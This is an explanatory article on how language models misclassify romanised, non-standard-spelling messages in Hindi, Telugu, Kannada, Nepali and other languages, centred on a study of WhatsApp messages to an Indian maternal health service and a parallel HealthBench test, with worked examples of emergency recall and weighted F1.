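# Romanised and non-standard spelling in low-resource languages: how language models misclassify it, and the risk in health triage

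## Writing a language in Latin letters, and what triage asks of a model

Hindi books and newspapers use the Devanagari script, and Telugu and Kannada have their own scripts. On phones, many speakers type these languages in Latin letters instead. *The Invisible Gap* (Sharma, Meesala and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "how are you?", which is *aap kaise hain* in Hindi, *meeru ela unnaru* in Telugu and *neevu hegiddira* in Kannada. Text typed this way is called romanised text. A language's native script is the one normally used to print it.

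Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now receive a lot of romanised text, and they tend to classify it less accurately than the same content in native script. The script gap is a model's score on native-script text minus its score on romanised text, in percentage points. A wrong label is a nuisance in many uses, but it is more serious in triage, the sorting of patients or messages by how urgently they need care, where it can leave a woman who is bleeding waiting behind people with questions about diet. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) tested models on WhatsApp messages to a maternal and newborn health organisation in India and found gaps of up to 24 points.

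### Spelling without a standard

One message from that organisation shows most of the difficulties of romanised text: *8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye*. The sender is asking what a woman should and should not do in the eighth month of pregnancy. The grammar and every word except the English *month* are Hindi, written in Latin letters. Using words from two languages in one message is called code-mixing. It often accompanies romanisation, but each can occur without the other. A Hindi speaker can put an English word in a Devanagari sentence, or romanise a sentence with no English in it.

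Romanised text also differs from formal transliteration. Transliteration means rewriting text in another script without changing its language, and scholars have strict schemes for it. The International Alphabet of Sanskrit Transliteration gives each Devanagari letter a fixed Latin counterpart, adding dots and bars where the plain alphabet has too few letters. Under that scheme the Hindi word भ्रष्टाचार, "corruption", is always *bhraṣṭācāra*, and a simple program can restore the Devanagari (back-transliteration) without guessing. Hardly anyone texts like this. Chinese speakers who type in Latin letters share a standard, pinyin, but Roark, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues (2020), in *Processing South Asian Languages Written in the Latin Script*, point out that South Asian languages have no such system in common use, and people write roughly what they hear. Commenters on one blog post spelt the word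 for corruption *bhrastachar*, *bhrashtachar*, *barashtachaar* and *bharastachar*.

Without a standard, it is hard to say what counts as a typing error. In *Sentence-Level Back-Transliteration of Romanized Indian Languages*, Kumar, Kakadiya and colleagues list twelve romanised forms of भारतीय ("Indian"), ignoring differences in capitalisation. *Bharatoy* is probably a typing error, because *o* is next to *i* on the keyboard. But *bharatiya* and *bhartiya* are both ordinary spellings, and *bhrtiya*, which omits two vowels, looks like a shortening that a hurried writer would use again. The *krna* in the pregnancy message, for *karna* ("to do"), is the same kind of shortening. Spelling that follows no agreed norm is called non-standard orthography.

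Roark and colleagues asked native speakers how they would write a given word in the Latin script, and then whether they could think of other ways. The average was 1.8 spellings per word for Hindi, 2.0 for Kannada, 2.3 for Telugu, and 4.2 for Gujarati and Urdu. These averages are a poor basis for ranking the languages, because some annotators offered more alternatives than others. They may well also be lower than the number of spellings a large population uses on its phones, because only a few people were asked.

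A single spelling can also stand for several words. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, *Mere sir me dard hai* means "I have a headache", and *sir* is the Hindi word for head (सिर). In *Main sir se milne ja rha* ("I'm on my way to meet sir"), it is the polite form of address (सर). *Kar* can be "do" or "car". This happens partly because the Latin alphabet has too few letters. Bengali has separate letters for a *t* made against the teeth and a *t* made further back in the mouth, but the conversion table in *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (Gharami, Muhtaseem and colleagues, 2025) writes both as *t*. A Hindi reader can tell that *sir* means "head" from the neighbouring *dard*, "pain", but a program that converts one word at a time cannot use that clue. This matters in a maternity service because the triage rules that Khullar and colleagues wrote treat a headache as an emergency.

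### Why people type this way

The usual explanation for writing in Latin letters is the keyboard. Gharami and colleagues count 47 base letters in Devanagari, before vowel marks and joined consonants, and fitting them onto a phone's 26-key layout forces users to keep switching modes. Many scripts also went a long time without a decent keyboard. *Writing Across the World's Languages* (van Esch, Sarbar and colleagues, 2019), a report on Google's phone keyboard, describes communities that could not easily find a way to type their own script and so developed "online" spellings, typically in Latin letters. Multilingual users would also have to learn a new layout for each script, according to the paper on *Aksharantar* (2022), a dataset for transliterating Indian languages.

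Keyboards don't fully explain romanisation, though. Native-script keyboards now exist, but Kumar and colleagues observe that people still default to Latin letters because they find them faster and easier. Roark and colleagues note that Urdu and Sindhi speakers also romanise widely, even though the Perso-Arabic script is relatively easy to put on a keyboard. Status plays some part. In user studies by van Esch and colleagues, Hindi speakers associated the Latin alphabet with English and saw it as trendier than Devanagari. The dominance of English on the internet also plays a part, as *Low-Resource Transliteration for Roman-Urdu and Urdu Using Transformer-Based Models* (2025) notes for Urdu, Hindi, Bengali and Arabic.

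Many Pakistani users add romanised Urdu words to their phone's dictionary by hand, according to *Analysing Emergent Users' Text Messages Data and Exploring its Benefits* (2018). Each added word makes later romanised messages quicker to type, which reinforces the habit. Schooling probably matters too, because anyone who learned to type on a computer at school most likely used an English layout, but none of these works measures its effect.

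### How common it is

Khullar and colleagues provide what they describe as the first count from a healthcare setting. They worked with a nonprofit they do not name, whose programmes have reached over 41 million caregivers and patients in nine Indian states since 2014. Mothers, pregnant women and relatives send it questions on WhatsApp about pregnancy and newborns. The researchers drew 3,153 single messages from about 133,000 conversations. The table gives their counts and the percentages calculated from them.

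| Language | Native script | Romanised | Romanised share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 158 | 702 | 82% |
| Telugu | 140 | 383 | 73% |
| Punjabi | 129 | 227 | 64% |
| Kannada | 253 | 210 | 45% |
| Nepali | 125 | 87 | 41% |
| Marathi | 253 | 165 | 39% |
| All, with 321 English messages | 1,058 | 1,774 | 56% |

Khullar and colleagues put the Hindi share at 83%, but 702 of 860 is 82%. They stratified the sample, choosing messages to cover each language and a range of lengths rather than drawing at random from the whole set. The overall share of 56% therefore depends on how many messages they took from each language, and it is not an estimate for the service as a whole, let alone for India. The shares within each language are more informative, although stratifying by length could shift those too if romanised messages tend to be longer or shorter than the rest.

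The differences between languages also offer evidence about why people romanise. Hindi, Marathi and Nepali all use Devanagari, so their speakers face much the same keyboard problem, yet the Hindi share is about twice that of either Marathi or Nepali. Something other than the script must explain the gap, whether region, age, education or local custom.

Measurements from elsewhere are less direct. Gharami and colleagues cite a 2014 study of Hindi-English social media in which 93.17% of posts by native Hindi speakers were in Latin script and 2.93% in Devanagari. That study is twelve years old and looked at code-mixed content, where Latin letters are likely to be unusually common. In the 2018 study of Pakistani phone users, 71% of 106 survey respondents said they type messages in romanised Urdu. A small survey of self-reported habits is weaker evidence than a count of messages, but it suggests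 the practice extends well beyond Hindi and beyond India.

The evidence for Nepali is less consistent. Rimal and Rimal (2026), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Adaptation in Comparable-Sized LLMs*, call romanised Nepali the dominant medium of informal digital communication in Nepal, but most of the Nepali messages in the health sample were in Devanagari. Perhaps people write more formally to a health service than to friends, or perhaps Nepali speakers who use an Indian service have different habits. It is hard to tell with 212 messages in the sample.

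### Many speakers, little text

Many people type this way, but a language can have many speakers and still be low-resource, meaning that little text is available for training models. The term also applies to a written form of a language. Gharami and colleagues put the number of Hindi speakers at about 609 million and of Bengali speakers at 284 million. In *Hindi Reading Comprehension*, Lal, Rayson and El-Haj (2025) call Hindi written in Devanagari low-resource, while noting that Hindi is the fourth most spoken language in the world. The shortage is worse for romanised Hindi.

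Roark and colleagues explain why romanised text is hard to collect. People use it mostly in private conversation, which developers cannot collect. Romanised text on the open web has mixed origins and unclear licensing, and it is also hard to find. To find romanised Telugu, for example, developers need software that recognises it, and that software must be trained on romanised Telugu. Publishers release the same text in translation, but people have little reason to publish it in both scripts. According to Sharma and colleagues, romanised Hindi mixed with English (Hinglish) is the romanised Indian variety most widely represented in public collections, while romanised Telugu and Kannada appear far less often.

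Developers have responded by generating synthetic text. The Hindi part of the dataset that Gharami and colleagues built has nearly 1.8 million pairs of romanised and Devanagari text. Software that follows the formal transliteration scheme produced about 1.66 million of these, and a language model imitating casual typing produced another 150,000. Only about 15,000 pairs, less than 1%, contain romanised text from actual users. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes training data made by translating English documents into Indian languages and then having a language model rewrite a subset in Latin letters. It cautions that the result is not an independent collection of documents. Synthetic text can teach a model a language's words in Latin letters, but it is less clear that it can teach the spellings people use unless someone deliberately adds variation,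 as Rimal and Rimal did by allowing both *cha* and *chha* for the same Nepali syllable.

The shortage matters partly because of how a model processes text. Software called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are often shorter than a word, using a fixed list that engineers derive from the most frequent letter sequences in a large collection of text. A frequent word may be a single token, while a rare one breaks into several. Most of these collections are largely English, so other languages usually need more tokens for the same content. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) found that the tokeniser of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, used 1.57 times as many tokens for Hindi sentences in Devanagari as for the same sentences in English. Two spellings of one Nepali word, *khana* and *khaana*, can also reach the model as different sequences of tokens.

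### What the triage labels mean

Triage was first done by people, such as a nurse at a hospital door deciding who sees a doctor first. In a messaging service, triage means deciding which messages need a human reply at once. In the study by Khullar and colleagues, the model receives one message, a set of rules and a list of emergency symptoms, and must choose one of three labels.

Emergency covers any message that indicates, or could plausibly indicate, a symptom needing urgent care, such as bleeding, difficulty breathing, high fever, jaundice or a baby who has stopped feeding. Non-Emergency is for concerns that clearly do not need urgent attention, such as diet, mild constipation, teething or an administrative question. Insufficient Information is for messages too vague to place in either category. One of the researchers' examples is *Main ek BP patient hoon* ("I am a BP patient"), where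 the sender reports a blood pressure problem but mentions no reading or symptom.

A symptom that could plausibly be urgent belongs under Emergency even when the sender doesn't say how severe it is, while a message that might describe an emergency but lacks key details belongs under Insufficient Information. Reasonable people could disagree about how these definitions apply to many short messages. Khullar and colleagues gave both the human annotators and the models a tie-breaking rule, which was to choose Emergency when in doubt between the two.

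That rule makes sense because the two kinds of error do different harm. Under-triage means rating a case less urgent than it is, and in pregnancy or with a newborn the delay can do permanent harm. Over-triage means rating a case more urgent than it is, which takes up staff time and perhaps leads to a frightening and expensive trip to a clinic. If it happens often enough, it also slows the response to real emergencies. When a model labels a true emergency Insufficient Information, the harm depends on what the service does next. If the service asks a follow-up question within minutes, the delay may do little harm. If the message joins an ordinary queue, the sender waits as long as someone with a question about teething.

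### Two scores that can disagree

Researchers commonly judge a triage system by two numbers. Emergency recall is the share of true emergencies that the system labels as emergencies. Weighted F1 summarises performance on all the labels at once. For each label, precision $P$ is the share of the system's uses of the label that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of the cases truly belonging to the label that the system finds. F1 combines them:

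$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times \text{correct}}{\text{true cases} + \text{predicted cases}}$$

Weighted F1 is the average of these F1 scores, with each label counting in proportion to how often it truly occurs.

Suppose a service receives 100 messages, of which 20 are emergencies, 60 are not, and 20 are too vague to judge. Two invented systems, A and B, label them as follows. Each row shows the labels assigned to messages with a given true label. E means Emergency, NE means Non-Emergency, and II means Insufficient Information.

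| True label | A: E | A: NE | A: II | B: E | B: NE | B: II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency (20) | 16 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Non-Emergency (60) | 10 | 42 | 8 | 2 | 54 | 4 |
| Insufficient Information (20) | 4 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 4 | 14 |

System A catches 16 of the 20 emergencies, an emergency recall of 80%. It uses the label Emergency 30 times, so its F1 for that label is 2 × 16 / (20 + 30) = 0.640. The same formula gives 0.778 for Non-Emergency and 0.571 for Insufficient Information. Weighted F1 is therefore 0.2 × 0.640 + 0.6 × 0.778 + 0.2 × 0.571 = 0.709.

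System B catches only 12 emergencies, a recall of 60%. Its F1 scores are 0.667, 0.885 and 0.667, and its weighted F1 is 0.798. That is nearly nine points higher than the other system's, although System B misses twice as many emergencies.

Most of B's gain comes from the Non-Emergency label, which carries 60% of the weight. B also has the higher F1 on Emergency, because it raises far fewer false alarms (4 against 14) and F1 weights precision and recall equally. The better system for a service depends on how much worse it considers a missed emergency than a false alarm. Moving from A to B adds four missed emergencies and removes ten false alarms. If only those errors count, B is the better choice when a missed emergency is less than 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. A maternity service is very unlikely to set the ratio that low.

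Weighted F1 and emergency recall also move in opposite directions on real messages. When Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each message in native script and reason about it before choosing a label, its weighted F1 on romanised messages rose from 75.9% to 77.7%, but its emergency recall fell from 64.3% to 51.7%.

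## Triage of real messages to a maternal health service

Khullar and colleagues had eight language models label the 3,153 WhatsApp messages and compared the results with reference labels. In the first version of the study, from December 2025, a group of models supplied the reference labels, and some of those models were also being tested. For the 2026 revision, human annotators labelled the messages. The revision is the better guide to the models' accuracy, but the first version still has some useful detail.

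### The labels, the models and the prompt

Annotators labelled 200 of the messages a second time, independently, and the two sets of labels matched on 87.5% of them. Some matches would happen by luck, so the researchers also give Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. The kappa was 0.74, which implies that $p_e$ was about 52%.

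*Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes a WhatsApp service run by the nonprofit Noora Health. Two clinicians there sorted 769 patient messages into emergencies and non-emergencies. They agreed on 83% of them, with a kappa of 0.626, which is respectable for this kind of task. With this much disagreement, though, some of a model's "errors" will be cases where a second annotator would have agreed with the model. Disagreement could also affect the gap in model scores between romanised and native-script messages. If annotators find romanised messages harder to judge, their labels for those messages will contain more mistakes, and every model will score slightly lower on them.

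Two of the eight models, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, were commercial. DeepSeek V3, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B (Qwen3-80B) are large models that anyone can download. The other three, Mixtral, Qwen2.5-7B and Sarvam-M, are smaller, and Sarvam-M's developers optimised it for Indian languages.

All eight models used the same prompt. Khullar and colleagues chose it by testing four on 500 of the messages: a bare description of the task, a version with labelled examples, and two versions with triage rules and a list of emergency symptoms. One of the last two required step-by-step reasoning, and the other required a direct answer. The direct version had the highest weighted F1 and the highest emergency recall. The models received each message exactly as the sender had typed it and ran at temperature zero, which makes output as repeatable as possible. They gave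 a short explanation with each label.

A fixed prompt makes the models comparable, but its wording may have contributed to the result. The definition of Insufficient Information, as printed in the first version, covers "vague, incomplete, or poorly written messages" that hint at symptoms without confirming them. Under a separate rule, the model must use that label when a message is so vague that it matches no symptom. Romanised text can easily look poorly written, and a question about diet matches no symptom. Another rule forbids penalising informal or ungrammatical messages, but it applies only where a symptom match is still possible, so it doesn't cover general questions. The wording can't be the whole explanation, because native-script messages went through the same prompt, but a prompt that didn't mention poor writing might have produced a smaller gap.

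Some evidence suggests that instructions matter this much in medical triage. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), five newer models scored 63.6% when the test constrained the form of their answers and 70.1% in a more natural format. That 6.5-point difference is about as large as the script gap for the weaker models in the top group here. A different prompt might change the scores for both scripts equally and leave the gap the same, but a test with a single prompt can't show whether it would.

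### Scores by model and language

The five large models reached a weighted F1 between the high 70s and the low 80s. Qwen2.5-7B and Sarvam-M scored 10 to 15 points lower, and Mixtral scored well below both. All eight models did worst on romanised messages. Most did about as well on native-script messages as on English ones, or slightly better, so Hindi and Telugu themselves were not the problem. Despite its specialisation, Sarvam-M scored nearly 7 points lower on romanised text than on native script.

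Among the five large models, the average loss on romanised text ranged from 1 to 8 points. GPT-4o scored 78.5 on native script and 75.9 on romanised text, while Qwen3-80B scored 78.2 and 70.5. An organisation that compared these two only on native-script messages would find almost no difference, but the gap would be more than five points when users wrote in romanised text.

Chance could account for some of these gaps. If F1 is treated as a simple percentage of correct answers, the difference between scores on 1,058 native-script and 1,774 romanised messages has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. GPT-4o's gap of 2.6 points is inside that margin, while Qwen3-80B's gap of 7.7 points is well outside it. It is safer to conclude that the gap depends heavily on the model and may be quite small for the best models on pooled data.

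The gaps within single languages are larger. In the revision, Nepali has the largest drops, often above 15 points and as high as 24. Kannada and Telugu also have large drops, while those for Marathi and Punjabi are moderate for most models. The Punjabi gap is small for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 but considerably larger for Qwen3-80B and DeepSeek V3.

The 24-point figure is the largest from dozens of combinations of model and language, and the largest of many noisy measurements is usually partly luck. The sample had only 87 romanised Nepali messages and 125 in native script, so a Nepali gap has a margin of error of roughly 12 points. A measured gap of 24 is therefore good evidence of a real loss, but the exact size is uncertain. The revision is also inconsistent. Its abstract gives 24 points as the maximum, but its text has some models losing 20 to 30 points in Kannada and Telugu. The higher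 range may be left over from the first version, which did report losses that large.

The first version reported a score for each leading model in every language and script. The table below gives the native-script score minus the romanised score, in points.

| Language | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 | Qwen3-80B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.2 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
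| Punjabi | 4.1 | 13.4 | 10.5 | 16.0 | 14.0 |
| Telugu | 11.4 | 13.8 | 8.3 | 23.9 | 12.9 |
| Nepali | 9.5 | 11.5 | 19.4 | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Marathi | 17.2 | 16.1 | 9.7 | 26.0 | 16.4 |
| Kannada | 18.3 | 6.7 | 8.9 | 26.4 | 23.8 |

These scores use the model-generated labels, so the individual numbers aren't reliable, but two patterns are still informative. All 30 gaps are positive, and Hindi has the smallest gap for every model. The Hindi result fits the fact that romanised Hindi is the best represented of these varieties in public text.

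The table also helps explain why the pooled gap is smaller than the gaps for most languages. Hindi makes up 40% of the romanised messages but only 15% of the native-script ones. All five models did better on romanised Hindi than on any other romanised language, so Hindi raises the pooled romanised score. GPT-4o's pooled gap in the first version was 6.0 points, but the simple average of its six language gaps is 10.7. For Llama 4 the figures are 4.6 and 10.3. The pooled gap is closer to what a Hindi speaker would experience than to what someone writing in Marathi or Telugu would.

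### What happened to the emergencies

To see which mistakes produced these scores, Khullar and colleagues counted how often messages with each true label received each of the three possible labels. The figures are percentages, averaged over Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Qwen3-80B and DeepSeek V3.

| True label | Model's label | English | Native script | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Emergency | 68.1 | 66.8 | 65.4 |
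| Emergency | Non-Emergency | 16.1 | 21.2 | 15.3 |
| Emergency | Insufficient Information | 15.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Non-Emergency | Non-Emergency | 77.3 | 83.4 | 67.4 |
| Non-Emergency | Emergency | 2.5 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| Non-Emergency | Insufficient Information | 20.2 | 12.8 | 25.2 |
| Insufficient Information | Insufficient Information | 69.2 | 50.8 | 52.4 |
| Insufficient Information | Emergency | 11.5 | 28.8 | 25.0 |
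| Insufficient Information | Non-Emergency | 19.2 | 20.5 | 22.6 |

Emergency recall barely differs between the scripts. Of 1,000 emergencies written in native script, the models would recognise about 668 and label 212 Non-Emergency and 119 Insufficient Information. Of 1,000 romanised emergencies, they would recognise about 654 and label 153 Non-Emergency and 194 Insufficient Information. Romanisation adds about 14 missed emergencies per 1,000 to the 332 that the models miss in native script.

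Romanisation changes the kind of mistake more than the number of mistakes. When messages are romanised, 59 fewer emergencies per 1,000 are labelled Non-Emergency and 75 more are labelled Insufficient Information. Non-Emergency is the more dangerous mistake because it gives the service no reason to look at the message again soon, whereas Insufficient Information leaves the matter open. On these averages, a woman who romanises is slightly less likely to have her emergency recognised, but also less likely to have it dismissed.

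Suppose that labelling an emergency Insufficient Information does a fraction $c$ of the harm of labelling it Non-Emergency. The total harm per 1,000 emergencies is then $212 + 119c$ for native script and $153 + 194c$ for romanised text, and these are equal when $c$ is about 0.79. With quick follow-up, $c$ is probably far lower than that, and misclassification does somewhat less harm in romanised text than in native script. Without quick follow-up, $c$ is close to 1 and misclassification does more harm in romanised text.

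Emergency recall barely differs on romanised text when the six languages are pooled, but this may not hold for a particular language. GPT-4o's recall was lower on romanised text in four of the six languages, and Qwen3-80B's was lower in five. Hindi makes up a large share of the romanised messages, which may hide part of this loss in the pooled figures, as it does for F1. The figures for individual languages are noisier, though, because each language has far fewer emergencies than the pool.

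Other maternal health systems have had mixed results in detecting emergencies. Jagga and colleagues report a recall of 56.5% for an earlier version of their system, in which a model worked from a list of danger signs. In *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) report a recall of 86.7%, or 78 of 90 emergencies, but they tested the system on questions they had generated from patient profiles written by experts. Their test also graded urgency more finely, and the system caught 95.6% of the cases that needed help immediately and 77.8% of those that needed care the same day.

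That last result may also apply to the WhatsApp study. Under its rules, any mention of dizziness, back pain or leg pain is an emergency, so its single Emergency label must cover a wide range of danger. A recall of 65% is less alarming than it looks if models mostly miss the milder cases, but not if they miss heavy bleeding as often as back pain. The three labels alone don't show which is true.

### What happened to ordinary questions

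Romanisation mainly harms the classification of messages that are not emergencies. The models correctly labelled 83.4% of these messages in native script, but only 67.4% in romanised text. The share they labelled Insufficient Information roughly doubled, from 12.8% to 25.2%, as did the share they labelled Emergency, from 3.8% to 7.4%. For example, GPT-4o labelled the romanised question about what to do in the eighth month of pregnancy as Insufficient Information, but labelled a very similar question in Marathi script as Non-Emergency.

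These mistakes also take up staff time. Suppose a service receives 1,000 messages, 200 of which are emergencies. If all of them are in native script, the models flag about 164 as emergencies, and 19% of those are false alarms. If all of them are romanised, the models flag about 190, and 31% of those are false alarms. The number of messages marked Insufficient Information also grows from about 126 to about 240, so a service that follows up each one has nearly twice as many questions to send.

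Human annotators labelled only 2.4% of the messages (about 76) Insufficient Information. The models used this label far more often in every script. There are too few truly vague messages to compare the scripts on such messages, so the bottom three rows of the table deserve little weight.

### Agreement between models

Another measure of the effect of script is how often different models give the same answer, which can be calculated without correct labels. The same four models all agreed on 68.2% of English messages, 66.5% of native-script messages and 56.8% of romanised ones. Khullar and colleagues interpret lower agreement as a sign of greater uncertainty about the correct label.

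Agreement doesn't measure accuracy, since all four models can make the same mistake. But agreement falls on romanised messages, which would not happen if romanisation only pushed every model towards the same wrong label on the same messages. The models must also be reacting differently to the same romanised message. A service that switched models would therefore change which patients receive a wrong label, even if the overall score stayed the same.

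### Why the two versions give different numbers

The fall in agreement also reveals a problem with the first version's labels, which treated the answer preferred by a group of models as correct. A model under test loses points whenever it disagrees with the group. Models disagree more often on romanised messages, so their scores there fall even if they are no less accurate. The labels can also inflate scores, because when most of the models make the same mistake on a romanised message, that mistake is counted as correct.

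The first bias seems to have been stronger. The first version reported average losses of 5 to 12 points across the leading models, with a mean of 8.5, compared with 1 to 8 points in the revision. GPT-4o's gap shrank from 6.0 to 2.6 points. The order of the languages also changed: Marathi had some of the largest gaps when models supplied the labels but only moderate ones when people did, while Nepali moved to the top. Because the ranking changes this much with the labels, it is not a sound basis for deciding which language needs help most.

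The first version also made the models look much safer, with missed-emergency rates of 6.5% for native script and 7.7% for romanised text. In the revision, the models fail to label about a third of emergencies as Emergency in either script. The two versions may not define the rate in exactly the same way, but a difference this large suggests that the models had been missing many of the same emergencies, which labels taken from models could not have revealed.

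In both versions of the study, models labelled romanised non-emergencies Insufficient Information nearly twice as often as native-script ones. The rates were 13.5% for romanised messages and 7.0% for native-script messages in the first version, and 25.2% and 12.8% in the revised version. This tendency to treat ordinary romanised questions as unclear is probably the study's most trustworthy result.

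Other researchers now quote both sets of numbers. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) cites a loss of 5 to 12 points, and Jagga and colleagues cite a loss of up to 24. The lower range averages over languages, while 24 is the single worst case. The like-for-like average went down, although a reader who saw both figures might think the gap had doubled.

### Romanised messages with and without English

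The first version also split the romanised messages by whether they mixed in words from another language, nearly always English. The five leading models averaged an F1 of 80.3 on the code-mixed messages and 70.4 on the purely romanised ones. The simple average of the same models' native-script scores across the six languages is 79.1. Taken at face value, these scores show that the models did no worse on romanised messages with some English in them than on native-script messages, and that the script gap affects only people who write romanised messages without English.

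A plausible reason for this is that English words have a standard spelling and are often the important ones in a health message. Noora Health's clinicians keep a list of how patients describe symptoms, which includes *bleeding ho rahi hai* ("bleeding is happening") and *chest mein dard* ("pain in the chest"). A model that recognised only *bleeding* would still have a good chance of choosing the right label. In a purely romanised message, even the word for the symptom may have an irregular spelling.

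However, the comparison uses labels from models, which probably agree with one another more when a message contains a clear English word, and that would raise the code-mixed score automatically. Code-mixed messages may also differ in length or subject. If Hindi speakers mix in English more than others do, part of the ten-point difference comes from the Hindi advantage. The direction of the effect is believable, but its size would need checking against human labels. If human labels confirm the effect, models do worse for the people who use the least English when they write, who are likely to include those with the least schooling.

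### Newer models

Newer models have replaced the ones in this study, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on models released in 2026. Jagga and colleagues studied the most similar setting, but they used Gemini 2.5 Flash, translated every message into English first and did not separate their results by script, so their results can't show whether the gap has narrowed.

General progress in triage gives some reason to expect smaller script gaps in newer models. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested both GPT-4o and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 on 112 psychiatric cases. GPT-4o was right in 42.0% of them and Opus 4.6 in 59.8%. But GPT-4o caught all 28 of the most urgent cases, which matter most, so there was no room for improvement there, and Opus 4.6 caught 27. A higher overall score also doesn't imply a smaller script gap. GPT-4o and Qwen3-80B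 scored almost the same on native script but very differently on romanised text. The scores from the WhatsApp study are best read as describing models from 2024 and 2025, and a service using a newer model would have to measure its own gap.

### Different people, different messages

The main weakness of field data is that the romanised and native-script messages came from different people, who may have been asking about different things. People who type in Devanagari may be older, live in another state or be writing for a relative, and they may ask longer questions or describe symptoms more formally. Any of these differences could make a message easier or harder to classify, whatever its script.

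The mix of labels alone could create a gap between scripts. In native script, the models correctly classified 83.4% of non-emergencies but only 66.8% of emergencies. If a smaller share of native-script messages were emergencies, their weighted F1 would tend to be higher even if script had no effect. The breakdown by true label avoids this problem because it compares emergencies with emergencies, though the emergencies may not have been equally clear in both scripts.

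Some of the differences in the models' results between English, native-script and romanised messages probably come from what people wrote rather than the script they used. The models labelled 21.2% of native-script emergencies Non-Emergency, compared with 16.1% of English ones and 15.3% of romanised ones. If irregular spelling were the only difference between the groups, the models should have missed romanised emergencies most often. People who write in native script may describe emergencies less directly, or romanised messages may more often name the symptom in English.

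Field data could also understate the script gap if romanised messages happen to be clearer in content. Separating the effect of script from the effect of content requires the same message in both scripts. Khullar and colleagues built a second test this way from a public set of health questions.

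## The same message in two scripts

A parallel test gives a model the same message twice, once in native script and once in romanised text. The symptom and the correct label are the same in both versions, so differences in the model's answers cannot be due to the sender or the mix of labels.

Pairing also reduces the role of chance. Suppose a model labels 453 messages in both scripts, and gets 13% of them right only in native script and 7% right only in romanised text. Its accuracy is 6 points higher in native script, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way. If each script had been tested on a different set of 453 messages, and the model had scored 75% on one set and 69% on the other, the margin would be nearly 6 points, because one set might have been harder.

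### Health questions in six languages

Khullar and colleagues took their messages from HealthBench, a public set of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Physicians had sorted the 453 prompts in its emergency referral section into three classes. Emergent prompts call for urgent care now, non-emergent prompts do not, and conditionally emergent prompts might, depending on a risk factor or circumstance that the conversation leaves out. HealthBench is mostly in English, so the researchers used GPT-4o to translate every prompt into Hindi, Punjabi, Marathi, Nepali, Kannada and Telugu, in both native script and romanised text.

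All five models in this test scored lower on the romanised versions, by an average of 5.4 points of weighted F1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about 3 points, about the same as on the WhatsApp messages, so the other four must have lost about 6 on average.

This result settles some of the doubts about the field data. The physicians judged the original prompts, so romanised spelling could not have affected their labels. Unlike the WhatsApp prompt, the HealthBench prompt has no Insufficient Information label and doesn't mention "poorly written" messages, yet the gap remains. The new prompt does tell models to use only what the message contains and to assume nothing else, which could push uncertain predictions towards the conditional class. But the penalty on romanised text doesn't depend on a single phrase in one prompt. It isn't limited to maternity care either, since these prompts cover other medical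 problems, such as pain and fever after colon surgery.

Khullar and colleagues also tested how stable the labels were by giving the prompts to Qwen3-32B, another Alibaba model, at five temperatures from 0 to 1. Higher temperatures make the output more random. The model changed its label more often on romanised prompts than on the same prompts in native script. Even a correct label on a romanised message is therefore less stable, and a service that runs its model above temperature zero could get a different label on a second attempt.

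### Which languages lose most

The gaps for Hindi and Punjabi were smaller on HealthBench than on the WhatsApp messages, while Kannada and Telugu had large gaps in both tests. The number of romanised prompts that Qwen3-32B mislabelled followed a similar order: 122 in Hindi, 128 in Punjabi, 156 in Nepali, 167 in Marathi, 177 in Kannada and 191 in Telugu. If it labelled all 453 prompts in each language, its error rate was 27% in Hindi and 42% in Telugu, although the questions were originally the same.

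These figures count errors and don't measure the gap between scripts, because a model that is weak in Telugu will make more mistakes in either script. Still, the order of the languages fits the idea that models do better in languages where they were trained on more text. The native script seems to have little effect, since Hindi and Marathi share one but the model made 37% more errors in romanised Marathi than in romanised Hindi.

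The reason the Hindi and Punjabi gaps shrank is less clear. Part of the field gap in these languages may have come from irregular spelling, or from romanising users asking different questions, and the parallel test removed both. GPT-4o may also write romanised Hindi in the spellings that models handle best. Romanised Kannada and Telugu seem to be hard for models even when neatly written.

### How well this isolates script

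Khullar and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from the way the text is written, not from its content or typing noise. The evidence on content is fairly strong, but the conclusion about typing noise is less secure, because such noise is a normal part of how people romanise. A hurried sender types *krna* for *karna*, while a translation program set to produce romanised Hindi will probably write *karna* every time. The 5.4-point gap is therefore for tidy romanised text, and it could well be larger for the spelling people actually use. Comparing it with the 1 to 8 points in the field data doesn't show whether it is, since the messages, labels and instructions all differ.

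The translations are a more serious weakness. Khullar and colleagues don't report that speakers of the six languages checked them. They also don't say whether GPT-4o romanised its own native-script translation or translated the English a second time. Two separate translations could differ in meaning, with "severe pain" in one and "pain" in the other, and that could be enough to change the label. GPT-4o may also write romanised Telugu less well than Telugu in its own script, in which case some of the apparent script gap comes from the translation. This effect would be worst in the languages with the least romanised text, which is where the gaps are large.

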